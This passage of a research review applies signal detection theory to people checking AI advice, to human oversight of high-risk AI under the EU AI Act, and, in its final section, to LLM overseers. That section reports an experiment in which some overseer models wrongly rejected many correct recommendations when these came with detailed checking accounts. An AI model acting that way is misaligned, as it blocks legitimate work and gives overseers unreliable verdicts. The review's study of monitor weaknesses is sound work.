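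Kokje and colleagues also gave people the model's rating of how similar two faces were. Ratings above 60% counted as a match, so those close to 60% marked doubtful cases. Showing the rating on request instead of automatically made no overall difference. People requested it for 20% of the model's wrong answers and 12% of its right ones, so they had some sense of which to doubt. They did worse on pairs where they requested the rating, but this doesn't show that the rating did harm, because they probably requested it for the hardest pairs.

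### Implications for design

A warning at the start of a session is easy to add, but Peters and Scharlau's result gives designers no reason to rely on it as a safeguard. This is one of the firmer null results, with thousands of decisions in each group, though it applies only to a single mild instruction. A reminder beside every answer looks more promising, at least for short tasks, but users who see the same reminder for months may learn to ignore it.

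Explanations suit users who accept too little advice from an AI that is much better at the task than they are. For other users, a designer should first check how often they accept wrong answers that come with an explanation. Sources let people check the answer, but few people open links. Showing the relevant passage beside the answer might help more, although Kim and colleagues didn't test this. A confidence score is worth showing if it separates right answers from wrong ones on that task and users know enough to take over when the score is low.

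The timing of advice can shift people's errors between accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. Making advice optional seems to reduce agreement with the AI, and showing it only after a disagreement increases agreement. The null results from Kokje and colleagues and from Benk and Miller are too imprecise to show whether timing or evidence tools can also raise d′, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

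Settling whether one design helps people spot wrong advice better than another would take much larger experiments. With an AI as accurate as the face-recognition model, a study would need about 800 wrong answers for each design, or nearly 11,000 decisions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in d′. Kokje and colleagues had 258 wrong answers per condition. Researchers could use fewer decisions by making the AI wrong more often, but people who see more errors may become more suspicious, so the results might not apply to a reliable AI.

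## When do the numbers mislead?

Estimates of d′ and c can easily be wrong by more than the effects that researchers are looking for. They depend on how many mistakes the AI made, which decisions the researcher counted, and whether people behaved as the model assumes.

### Too few AI errors

Suppose someone makes 50 decisions with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and accepts 41 of its 45 right answers. The false-alarm rate then depends on only five wrong answers. If the person accepts one of the five, d′ is 2.0. If they accept three, it is 1.1. Luck alone could produce either result. Someone who accepts 40% of wrong advice in the long run would accept at most one of five wrong answers about a third of the time, and three or more about a third of the time.

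Those figures include the log-linear correction, which researchers use because a rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z value. The correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases of each kind. One accepted error out of five becomes 1.5 out of 6, or 25%, and three out of five becomes 3.5 out of 6, or 58%.

The correction makes d′ calculable but adds no information. It also caps d′ at a value that depends on the length of the test. Someone who judged all 50 answers correctly would score 3.7, while someone who judged all 500 correctly would score 5.4. The entry on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an alternative that changes only the extreme rates, so that 0 out of 5 becomes 0.5 out of 5. It adds that if many people score 0% or 100%, the researcher should fix the test.

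Hierarchical Bayesian estimation makes better use of small samples. It assumes that each person's d′ and c come from a group distribution, and it estimates the group and the individuals together. The less data a person provides, the more their estimate moves toward the group average. Suppose people's true d′ averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one person's 50 decisions give a d′ of 2. An estimate from so few decisions has a standard error of about 0.6, so the hierarchical estimate is only about 1.4. With the same d′ from 500 decisions, it would be about 1.9.

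Peters and Scharlau used a model of this kind to analyze how their participants sorted images. They chose it partly because it accounts for uncertainty in the estimates. Their AI was right more often than wrong, which made some estimates less certain than others.

The method can't make up for a narrow set of AI errors. If every participant sees the same few wrong answers, adding participants shows more precisely how people handle those answers, but not how they would handle others. Giving different people different errors solves this. The method also pulls estimates for people who really are unusual towards the average, which is a drawback when judging individuals. For tests of job candidates, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends estimating sensitivity across several questions, because each question contains few errors. Estimating one person's d′ to within about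 0.3 would take roughly 1,000 decisions with an AI that is right 90% of the time.

### Which decisions count?

The table groups the decisions of Peters and Scharlau's participants by whether the advice matched their answer in the earlier session, when they had no advice.

| Decisions counted | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86% | 45% | 1.18 | −0.47 |
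| First answer differed from the advice | 74% | 35% | 1.05 | −0.13 |
| First answer matched the advice | 91% | 67% | 0.93 | −0.89 |

People look much readier to accept advice when the researcher counts every decision, because the count then includes the last row. Participants in that row had already chosen the AI's answer without its help, so most of their "acceptance" was probably just giving the same answer twice.

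The two usual measures also have different zero points. Participants' first answers matched 66% of the right advice and 33% of the wrong advice. If a researcher counts every match as acceptance, those rates give a c of 0, so someone who ignores the AI and keeps their first answers can look neutral. If the researcher counts only the decisions where the first answer and the advice disagree, the same person accepts no advice, and c is infinitely high before any correction.

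Zero is the wrong target for the criteria in the first two rows. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion is about −1.2 for all decisions, as calculated earlier, and about −0.65 for disagreements, where right advice outnumbered wrong advice by only 2 to 1. A c of −0.13 is well above both values.

Counting only disagreements leaves out the mistakes that people share with the AI. Participants ended up with the AI's wrong answer 2,595 times, and in 1,270 of those cases it had also been their own first answer. Researchers should count all decisions to measure how many AI errors end up in final answers, and only disagreements to measure how far advice changes people's minds, and they can easily report both.

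A change of mind isn't always due to the advice. When participants' first answer matched the AI's wrong answer, they still changed it in the second session a third of the time. The advice is very unlikely to have caused those changes, so people's answers must vary a good deal from day to day, or improve with practice. Some of their switches towards the AI's answer would probably have happened without the advice. Including some images without advice in the second session would show how many.

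### Comparing groups instead of people

In some experiments, one group works with advice and another without, so nobody gives both a first and a final answer. Four of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled have this design (the beer, book and hotel reviews and the news headlines), so for those they inferred acceptance from the difference between the groups. If 40% of people without advice disagree with the AI about a case, and 30% of people with advice do, the inferred acceptance rate for that case is 10/40, or 25%.

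This is a net figure, so it would be the same if half of the dissenters had adopted the AI's answer while some of those who initially agreed with the AI had abandoned its answer. It also doesn't measure any individual's d′ or c.

With small groups, the method can overstate how often people accept advice. Berger and colleagues set the acceptance rate to zero whenever the group with advice agreed with the AI less than the group without. For the hotel reviews, each group had about five people per review, and people working alone performed close to chance. Two groups of five people guessing at random will often differ by luck. Keeping the positive differences and setting the negative ones to zero gives an average acceptance rate of about 19%, even if everyone ignores the advice. This inflates the rate for right and wrong advice alike, so people look worse at telling them apart than they are.

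Another rule sets the rate to zero when everyone without advice already agrees with the AI. Advice can't increase agreement in these cases, so it would be better to exclude them. They are probably more common when the AI is right, and if so, the zeros lower the hit rate more than the false-alarm rate. Adding up the changes over all reviews before dividing would avoid both problems, since random increases and decreases would largely cancel out.

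### Merging messages, people and tasks

Suppose a screener with a d′ of 1 readily accepts the message "weapon" but resists the message "harmless". The last row combines equal numbers of right and wrong messages of each kind.

| Message | Accepts right message | Accepts wrong message | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Weapon" | 93% | 69% | 1.0 | −1 |
| "Harmless" | 31% | 7% | 1.0 | +1 |
| Both merged | 62% | 38% | 0.6 | 0 |

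This screener isn't using the aid at all. They search any bag that looks even slightly suspicious, whatever the message, which means accepting most "weapon" messages and rejecting most "harmless" ones. In the merged figures, they appear to be poor at judging advice and to have no leaning either way. Calculating d′ and c separately for each message would reveal their leaning towards searching.

Merging data from two people with those criteria has the same effect as merging data from two messages. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, a guide for linguists, therefore recommends calculating d′ and c for each participant. Berger and colleagues instead calculated them from participants' average acceptance rates within each dataset. But individual calculations are unreliable when each person sees only a few AI errors, so a hierarchical model is usually better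 than either method.

Merging tasks can also make users seem sensitive when they aren't. Suppose a user accepts a random 90% of answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time, and a random 30% from one that is right half of the time. The user can't tell either AI's right answers from its wrong ones, so d′ is zero for each. Merging 100 answers from each makes the user appear to accept 69% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.9. This sensitivity comes entirely from knowing which AI to trust more, which is still useful. Some of the sensitivity in Peters and Scharlau's experiment could have arisen the same way, because the advice became much less accurate partway through and participants may have accepted less of it during that stretch.

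### When people don't fit the model

The standard formulas assume that people's evidence varies equally for right and wrong advice. Suppose instead that its standard deviation is 1 unit for wrong advice and 1.25 units for right advice, and that its average is 1.5 units higher for right advice. A person whose cut-off is one unit above the average for wrong advice has a measured d′ of 1.4. If the cut-off moves two units lower, the measured d′ falls to 1.0, although the evidence hasn't changed. A warning that only made people stricter would therefore seem to have improved their judgment.

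Confidence ratings can reveal the problem, because they give several points on the ROC curve instead of one. If the researcher plots z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate), the points should fall on a straight line, with a slope of 1 if the spreads are equal. In the example the slope is 1/1.25, or 0.8. A measure that allows for unequal spreads is

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

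where s is the slope. In the example, d_a is 1.3 wherever the person puts the cut-off.

Language models' own confidence clearly breaks the equal-spread assumption. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested how well three small, older models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and between 0.57 and 0.78 for trivia questions at an ordinary setting. Cacioli gives about 0.8 as typical of human recognition memory. (The paper's formula for d_a puts s in front of the hit rate, which would be right if s were the inverse of the slope.) These results don't show whether people who check AI advice have the same pattern. Peters and Scharlau could find out for their task, since they collected a certainty rating for every decision, but they haven't yet analysed the ratings.

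People may also defer completely to the AI on some cases, as Tikhomirov and colleagues' results suggest. A user who judges each case might accept 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice, for a d′ of 2. If they start deferring on a random half of cases, the rates become 92% and 58%, and d′ drops to 1.2. The lower d′ describes their decisions fairly, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the user needs to get better at judging advice, when they need to judge it more often.

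Testing with blatant errors would reveal the habit of deferring, because this user would still accept half of them. Response times might also help, since deferring should be quick. If people switch between knowing and guessing, the ROC curve from their confidence ratings should be straighter than the usual bowed curve, though ratings can't always separate the two theories.

A third assumption is that the criterion stays constant. If it drifts during a session, people respond differently to the same evidence, which makes their sensitivity look lower than it is. If the criterion follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the measured d′ equals the true d′ divided by √(1 + σ²). For example, a true d′ of 2 would appear as 1.6 if σ were 0.75.

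Drift can also create false patterns from one decision to the next. A researcher might conclude that accepting one piece of advice makes people readier to accept the next, when both decisions just happened during a period when they were lenient. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* (Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates both effects in simulations and presents a model that corrects for them. The model treats each criterion as partly carried over from the last one and partly random. With 50 simulated people making 500 decisions each, the estimated drift correlated with the true drift at about 0.84, though the correlation was as low as 0.59 for some individuals.

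Few studies of AI advice collect that much data. Peters and Scharlau's participants made 216 decisions with advice, and participants in many other studies make fewer than 50. A cruder check is to compare acceptance rates early and late in the session. For this, researchers only need to record the order of the decisions and spread the AI's errors throughout the session.

### Answers that are neither right nor wrong

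Long AI answers are often partly right, so accepting them is neither a hit nor a false alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* deals with this by scoring each statement in a draft separately.

This works well for separate facts, but statements in a report are rarely independent. Someone who misses a wrong figure in the first paragraph will probably also miss the conclusion that depends on it, and counting these as two mistakes overstates how much the test has measured. Omissions fit this method even less well, because there is no statement to accept or reject. The paper lists leaving out relevant content among the common errors in machine-written summaries. A test could give candidates a list of points the answer should have covered and score omissions separately.

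Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a draft has 19 true statements for every unsupported one, and the person checking it has a d′ of 1.5. The best c is −0.43 if passing on a false statement is ten times as bad as changing a true one, and +0.50 if it is 40 times as bad. A single document can contain both kinds of error, such as a misspelt name and a wrong dose, so no single criterion is right for the whole document.

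The numbers can mislead when the AI doesn't give an answer. In the headline study that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure about 65% of the true headlines. Berger and colleagues followed the original researchers in counting "unsure" as a wrong answer, which put the AI's accuracy at 52%. When it did give an answer, it was right about 80% of the time. Under this rule, a person who believes a true headline after reading that the AI is unsure has "rejected wrong advice", although the AI didn't advise them to disbelieve it. Analysing the unsure cases separately would be cleaner.

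### Is "appropriate reliance" well defined?

Many studies aim for "appropriate reliance", often defined as people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that such definitions lack a statistical basis.

One objection to such definitions is that they depend on how decisions turned out. A person who follows advice that is 95% likely to be right has decided well, even when the advice turns out to be wrong. The definitions also count all mistakes equally, whether the AI's answer was slightly or far less likely to be right than the person's own. And they can lead to contradictory diagnoses. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, yet researchers who break down the errors often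 find that most came from overreliance.

Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with an ideal user who sees the same information and always makes the better bet. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then split the person's shortfall from the ideal into two parts. Reliance loss is what an ideal user would lose if forced to have the same reliance level as the person. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

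Suppose a person and an AI disagree 100 times. In 50 of these cases, some visible feature means that the AI is right 80% of the time, and in the other 50 it is right 40% of the time. An ideal user follows the AI only in the first 50 and gets 70 answers right. The losses in the table are numbers of right answers. (Guo and colleagues divide them by the ideal user's gain over always following the better party, which here is 70 − 60 = 10.)

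| | Follows the AI | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | 50 times | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| User who follows at random | 70 times | 54 | 4 | 12 |
| User who always follows | 100 times | 60 | 10 | 0 |

Signal detection theory compares people's criterion with the best one for their own d′, whereas Guo and colleagues compare their reliance with that of someone who misses nothing. Reliance loss is therefore different from a badly placed criterion, and discrimination loss is different from low sensitivity. In the last two rows, neither user can tell the two kinds of case apart, so both have a d′ of zero. They differ only in how readily they follow the AI, and the one who always follows it is doing the best they can. By Guo and colleagues' measures, that user has no discrimination loss and a large reliance loss, but would do worse by relying on the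 AI less.

The ideal user is still a useful standard, because d′ and c don't show how much there was to gain. In the hotel-review study, Guo and colleagues found that even an ideal user would barely have beaten the AI alone, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. They also reanalyzed a 2021 experiment with law school admission questions. People followed the AI too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations that show when the AI is likely to fail would therefore help more than general advice to trust it less.

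These results depend on estimating what an ideal user could have known, which is difficult when every case is unique. Guo and colleagues' main method assumes the ideal user could have predicted the outcomes in the data, which exaggerates the possible gain. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases. Their framework also requires people's unaided answers and a choice between only the person's answer and the AI's. They acknowledge that a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

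A defender of the usual definition could reply that the rates of accepting right and wrong advice describe what happened, and that the wrong treatment harms a patient however reasonable the doctor's decision was. Signal detection theory can also provide much of the missing statistical basis if we interpret "telling correct from incorrect" as d′ and "acting accordingly" as choosing the best criterion for that d′.

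The apparent contradiction then disappears. Take a user with a d′ of 0.5 and a c of −0.8, whose AI is right 80% of the time. In 100 cases, this user accepts 14 wrong answers and rejects 12 right ones, so most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice. They are right 74% of the time, less often than the AI alone. If both kinds of error are equally bad, their best criterion is −2.8, so they should accept the AI's advice even more often. A designer therefore can't work out which way to move the criterion just from which error is more common. Guo and colleagues rightly object to studies that assume otherwise, but their objection doesn't apply to studies that report d′ and compare c with its best value.

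## What does the theory say about human oversight of AI?

Many laws and ethical guidelines require a person to oversee AI systems that make or inform high-stakes decisions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that oversight reduces risk only if overseers reliably detect errors, which makes oversight a form of advice checking.

The influences on an overseer's sensitivity and criterion can be divided into features of the task, the system and the person. The examples in the table come mostly from experiments described earlier.

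| | Mainly affects sensitivity | Mainly affects the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Task | How alike right and wrong cases look | How rare errors are |
| System | Sources that the overseer can check | Explanations that make any answer more persuasive |
| Person | Knowledge of the subject | General trust in AI |

*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. How well they caught errors depended on what they had read beforehand and how the screen presented the information.

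Overseers need enough control to act on the errors they detect, because detecting an error prevents no harm if they can't stop the system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, drawing on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024).

### Noticing that a system is failing

An overseer may also have to notice that a whole system has become unreliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, more than a third of whom were final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They were told it had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right 90%, 60%, 50% and 0% of the time in successive blocks of ten.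 In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong picture, as a further clue to the malfunction.

All of the advice in the last block was wrong, and participants caught 58% of the errors. Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which should have protected them from simply following it, but they caught only 52%, compared with 65% in the other group. Afterwards, six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

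Ten cases give a physician little evidence of whether an AI's accuracy has dropped. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone and makes mistakes independently of the AI. They will disagree with it in 26% of cases when it is 90% accurate and in 44% when it is 60% accurate, or an average of 2.6 and 4.4 times in ten cases. Chance easily shifts either count by one or two. If the physician judges the AI by counting disagreements, d′ for noticing the drop is about 1.2. A hospital that pooled 100 cases would have a d′ of about 3.8. This supports Schlicker and colleagues' suggestion that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual physicians to detect malfunctions.

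Small numbers can't explain the last block, though, where this physician would disagree with the AI eight times out of ten. Participants may have blamed themselves for the disagreements. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's advice, confidence in their unaided answers fell as the AI got worse, although those answers did not become less accurate.

### When the error is unfairness

Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the theory to unfair outputs. Whether an overseer judges an output correctly then depends on the chosen standard of fairness.

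Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and an AI invites everyone who scored at least 70 on a test, 50 men and 30 women. All 200 outputs are fair by the standard that people with the same score should get the same treatment. Another standard is that the company should invite the same share of each group. With 80 places, it should have invited 40 men and 40 women, so the AI wrongly rejected the ten women just below the cut-off and wrongly invited the ten men with the lowest passing scores.

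An overseer objects to the rejection of those ten women and accepts everything else.

| Standard | Fair outputs accepted | Unfair outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Same score, same treatment | 190 of 200 | None exist |
| Same share of each group | 180 of 180 | 10 of 20 |

By the first standard, all ten of the overseer's objections were mistakes, and d′ is undefined because there was nothing to catch. By the second, all ten objections were justified, and the overseer caught half of the unfair outputs.

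Someone who sees one application at a time can't apply the second standard, because whether a rejection is unfair depends on how the AI treated the other applicants. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat group fairness as something to monitor across many decisions, over days or weeks. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes helping the overseer with software that flags outputs that may be unfair. But the software also needs a standard, and some of its alerts will be false, so the overseer has the usual problems of working with an alarm.

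Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, avoided the dispute over standards by teaching participants a single standard. In their online task, an employee deserved a pay raise if three performance scores averaged more than 3.5, and the signal was a decision that broke this rule. Participants practised until they had correctly predicted 18 of 20 consecutive decisions. They then reviewed 256 decisions by a panel of supervisors and flagged the decisions they suspected of bias. All 256 were close calls, and each was shown with the employee's name and photograph.

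In the first three studies, with 1,221 participants, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.7. Participants flagged denied raises more readily than granted ones, whether or not the employee deserved a raise. In the third study, the criterion differed by 0.41 between denials and awards. With that difference and the average d′, participants would flag about 82% of unfair denials and 20% of fair ones, compared with 69% of unfair awards and 11% of fair ones. Whether a decision harmed the employee had a far smaller effect on sensitivity, about 0.04 across the three studies.

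Stereotypes also shifted the criterion, though much less than harm did. Participants were somewhat more willing to flag a decision when a woman was denied a raise or a man was granted one. This happened even in the third study, where the panel made the same mistakes about men and women. Jakob and colleagues found no sign that stereotypes affected sensitivity. They point out that training people to recognise discrimination addresses poor sensitivity, but a misplaced criterion needs a different remedy, such as correcting beliefs about how common discrimination is.

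These participants had an easier job than most overseers, because they knew the rule and had all the scores it required. They were also detecting broken rules more than discrimination itself. The panel in the third study broke the rule often but had no gender bias.

In a European Commission (2025) study, human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI that either was or was not programmed for fairness. They followed both kinds of AI equally often. If they had recognised unfair recommendations and wanted to reject them, they should have followed the AI not programmed for fairness less often. The Commission concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

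### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software for sorting CVs and scoring credit among the high-risk uses. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) write in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that, under the article, overseers should understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much. Overseers should also be able to disregard or override its output and to stop the system.

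These duties don't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated in October 2026, an amendment adopted that year postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The oversight duty itself is unchanged, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment did little more than gain time.

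Under the Act, a system that meets official European standards is presumed to comply. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so it is still unclear what evidence of effective oversight will satisfy a regulator.

### How would a regulator test an overseer?

A test of human oversight would have to use cases with known answers to measure how often the overseer accepts right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. The tester would also need a judgment of how bad each kind of mistake is to compare the overseer's criterion with the best one for their d′. The regulator or the organisation using the system has to make that judgment, because an experiment can't supply it.

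Such a test needs many errors. An overseer who catches all 29 errors in a test has shown, with 95% confidence, only that they catch at least 90% of similar errors. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time would need to produce about 1,450 outputs to yield 29 errors.

Planting errors in a test is quicker, but it changes the base rate and therefore probably the overseer's criterion. Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 2 and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. If half of the outputs in the test are wrong, the best criterion is neutral and the overseer catches 84% of the errors. At work, where 2% of outputs are wrong, the best criterion for accepting output is −1.95. An overseer who moves only half that far will catch 51% of the errors. Hiding a few errors among ordinary work over several months would give a more realistic result.

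Langer, Lazar and Baum compare experiments with checklists, which are much cheaper. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been trained and told about the tendency to overtrust AI, and whether there is a stop button. An overseer could satisfy every item and still accept every output. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, telling people to be sceptical barely changed how they used advice. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on human oversight, lists as mistaken the assumptions that operators know what to do and are able to do it, and a checklist can easily leave both untested.

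Experiments measure what overseers do, but Langer, Lazar and Baum see drawbacks in them too. They require specialist staff, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat them, for example after an update to the AI or a change of personnel. When an experiment tests oversight for fairness, there may be no agreed correct answers to score against. The three researchers suggest using a checklist first and adding an experiment if the result is unclear. However, a checklist can give a clear result even when oversight is failing, and the experiment would then be skipped.

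Regulators would also have to decide what counts as success. Schlicker and colleagues offer two options: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. The physicians in their study did not consistently meet either standard. In the first block, they were right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI. In the later blocks, they did worse with the AI than participants did unaided. The first standard is nearly impossible to meet when the AI is very accurate and the person has only weak evidence of their own, because the person's best policy is then to accept almost all of the AI's advice.

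### How much does the overseer contribute?

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure how much of an aided decision comes from the person. Their measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how unpredictable something is. If X is the person's decision and Y is the system's advice, then

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here H(X) is the entropy of the person's decisions, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once the advice is known. Responsibility is 0 if the advice completely determines the decision and 1 if the two are unrelated. When the two possible decisions are equally common, H(X) is 1 bit. If the person also goes against each kind of message with the same probability r, responsibility is −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r).

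The table applies this to the standard model, with signals in half of the cases, a neutral AI and independent mistakes.

| User's d′ | AI's d′ | User's criterion for accepting advice | Correct decisions | User's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Best (−0.27) | 94% | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | Best (−0.83) | 90% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | Best (−2.64) | 93% | 2% |
| 1 | 3 | Too reluctant (−1) | 89% | 41% |

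The user in the third row formally makes every decision, but using the AI as well as possible means contributing almost nothing of their own. Blaming this user for a harmful error would make little sense. The organisation that paired this person with this system had more influence over the outcome. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that physicians may need to share accountability with hospitals and developers.

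In Douer and Meyer's two laboratory experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with participants' measured responsibility and with how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system, who relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than they should have, as in the last row of the table.

A large human contribution is therefore not evidence of good oversight, since someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have a responsibility of 100%. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human in the loop doesn't guarantee a meaningful contribution, and their measure can be used to detect when there is none. A regulator would still need the two acceptance rates to find out whether a contribution helps.

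### AI systems as overseers

Organisations increasingly use one AI model to check another's work. In *How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an overseer model accepts work too readily when it comes with a detailed account of how carefully another model checked it. Five models judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, each with several requirements. Every recommendation either met all the requirements or broke exactly one. The recommendations came with no account of checking, a short one or a detailed one. In the fullest version, the checking model claimed to have verified the requirement that the wrong recommendations broke.

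Across 4,551 judgments, the models rejected at least 99% of wrong recommendations, however detailed the accounts were. But three of the five models rejected many more correct recommendations when the account was fuller. Labels showing which restaurant each customer review described reduced these wrongful rejections, but fuller accounts still led to more of them.

| Correct recommendations rejected | No account, no labels | Fullest account, no labels | No account, labels | Fullest account, labels |
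|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. Without labels, their wrongful rejections rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. All five are older than today's strongest models, and five models are too few to show why some were more affected than others.

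In about 60% of wrongful rejections without labels, the overseer's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. With labels, this reason disappeared. About half of the remaining wrongful rejections happened because no review confirmed that the restaurant met a requirement. Qwen's confidence scores barely helped identify its mistakes, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

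On average across the five models without labels, a detailed account reduced missed errors from 1.4% to zero and raised wrongful rejections from 39% to 60%. If half the work is flawed, this tradeoff is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least 15 times as bad as rejecting correct work. If only 5% is flawed, missing an error would have to be about 285 times as bad.

The review that disproved a wrong recommendation was always visible, so the experiment can't show whether a persuasive account would hide an error that is harder to find. The near-perfect detection also makes the cause of the wrongful rejections less certain. Chen and colleagues attribute them to a stricter criterion for accepting work. But the fuller accounts might have made correct work look more like flawed work, which is a loss of sensitivity. When an overseer catches virtually every error, either change produces the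 same pattern. Testing the models on subtler errors, so that they miss some, would help tell the two apart.
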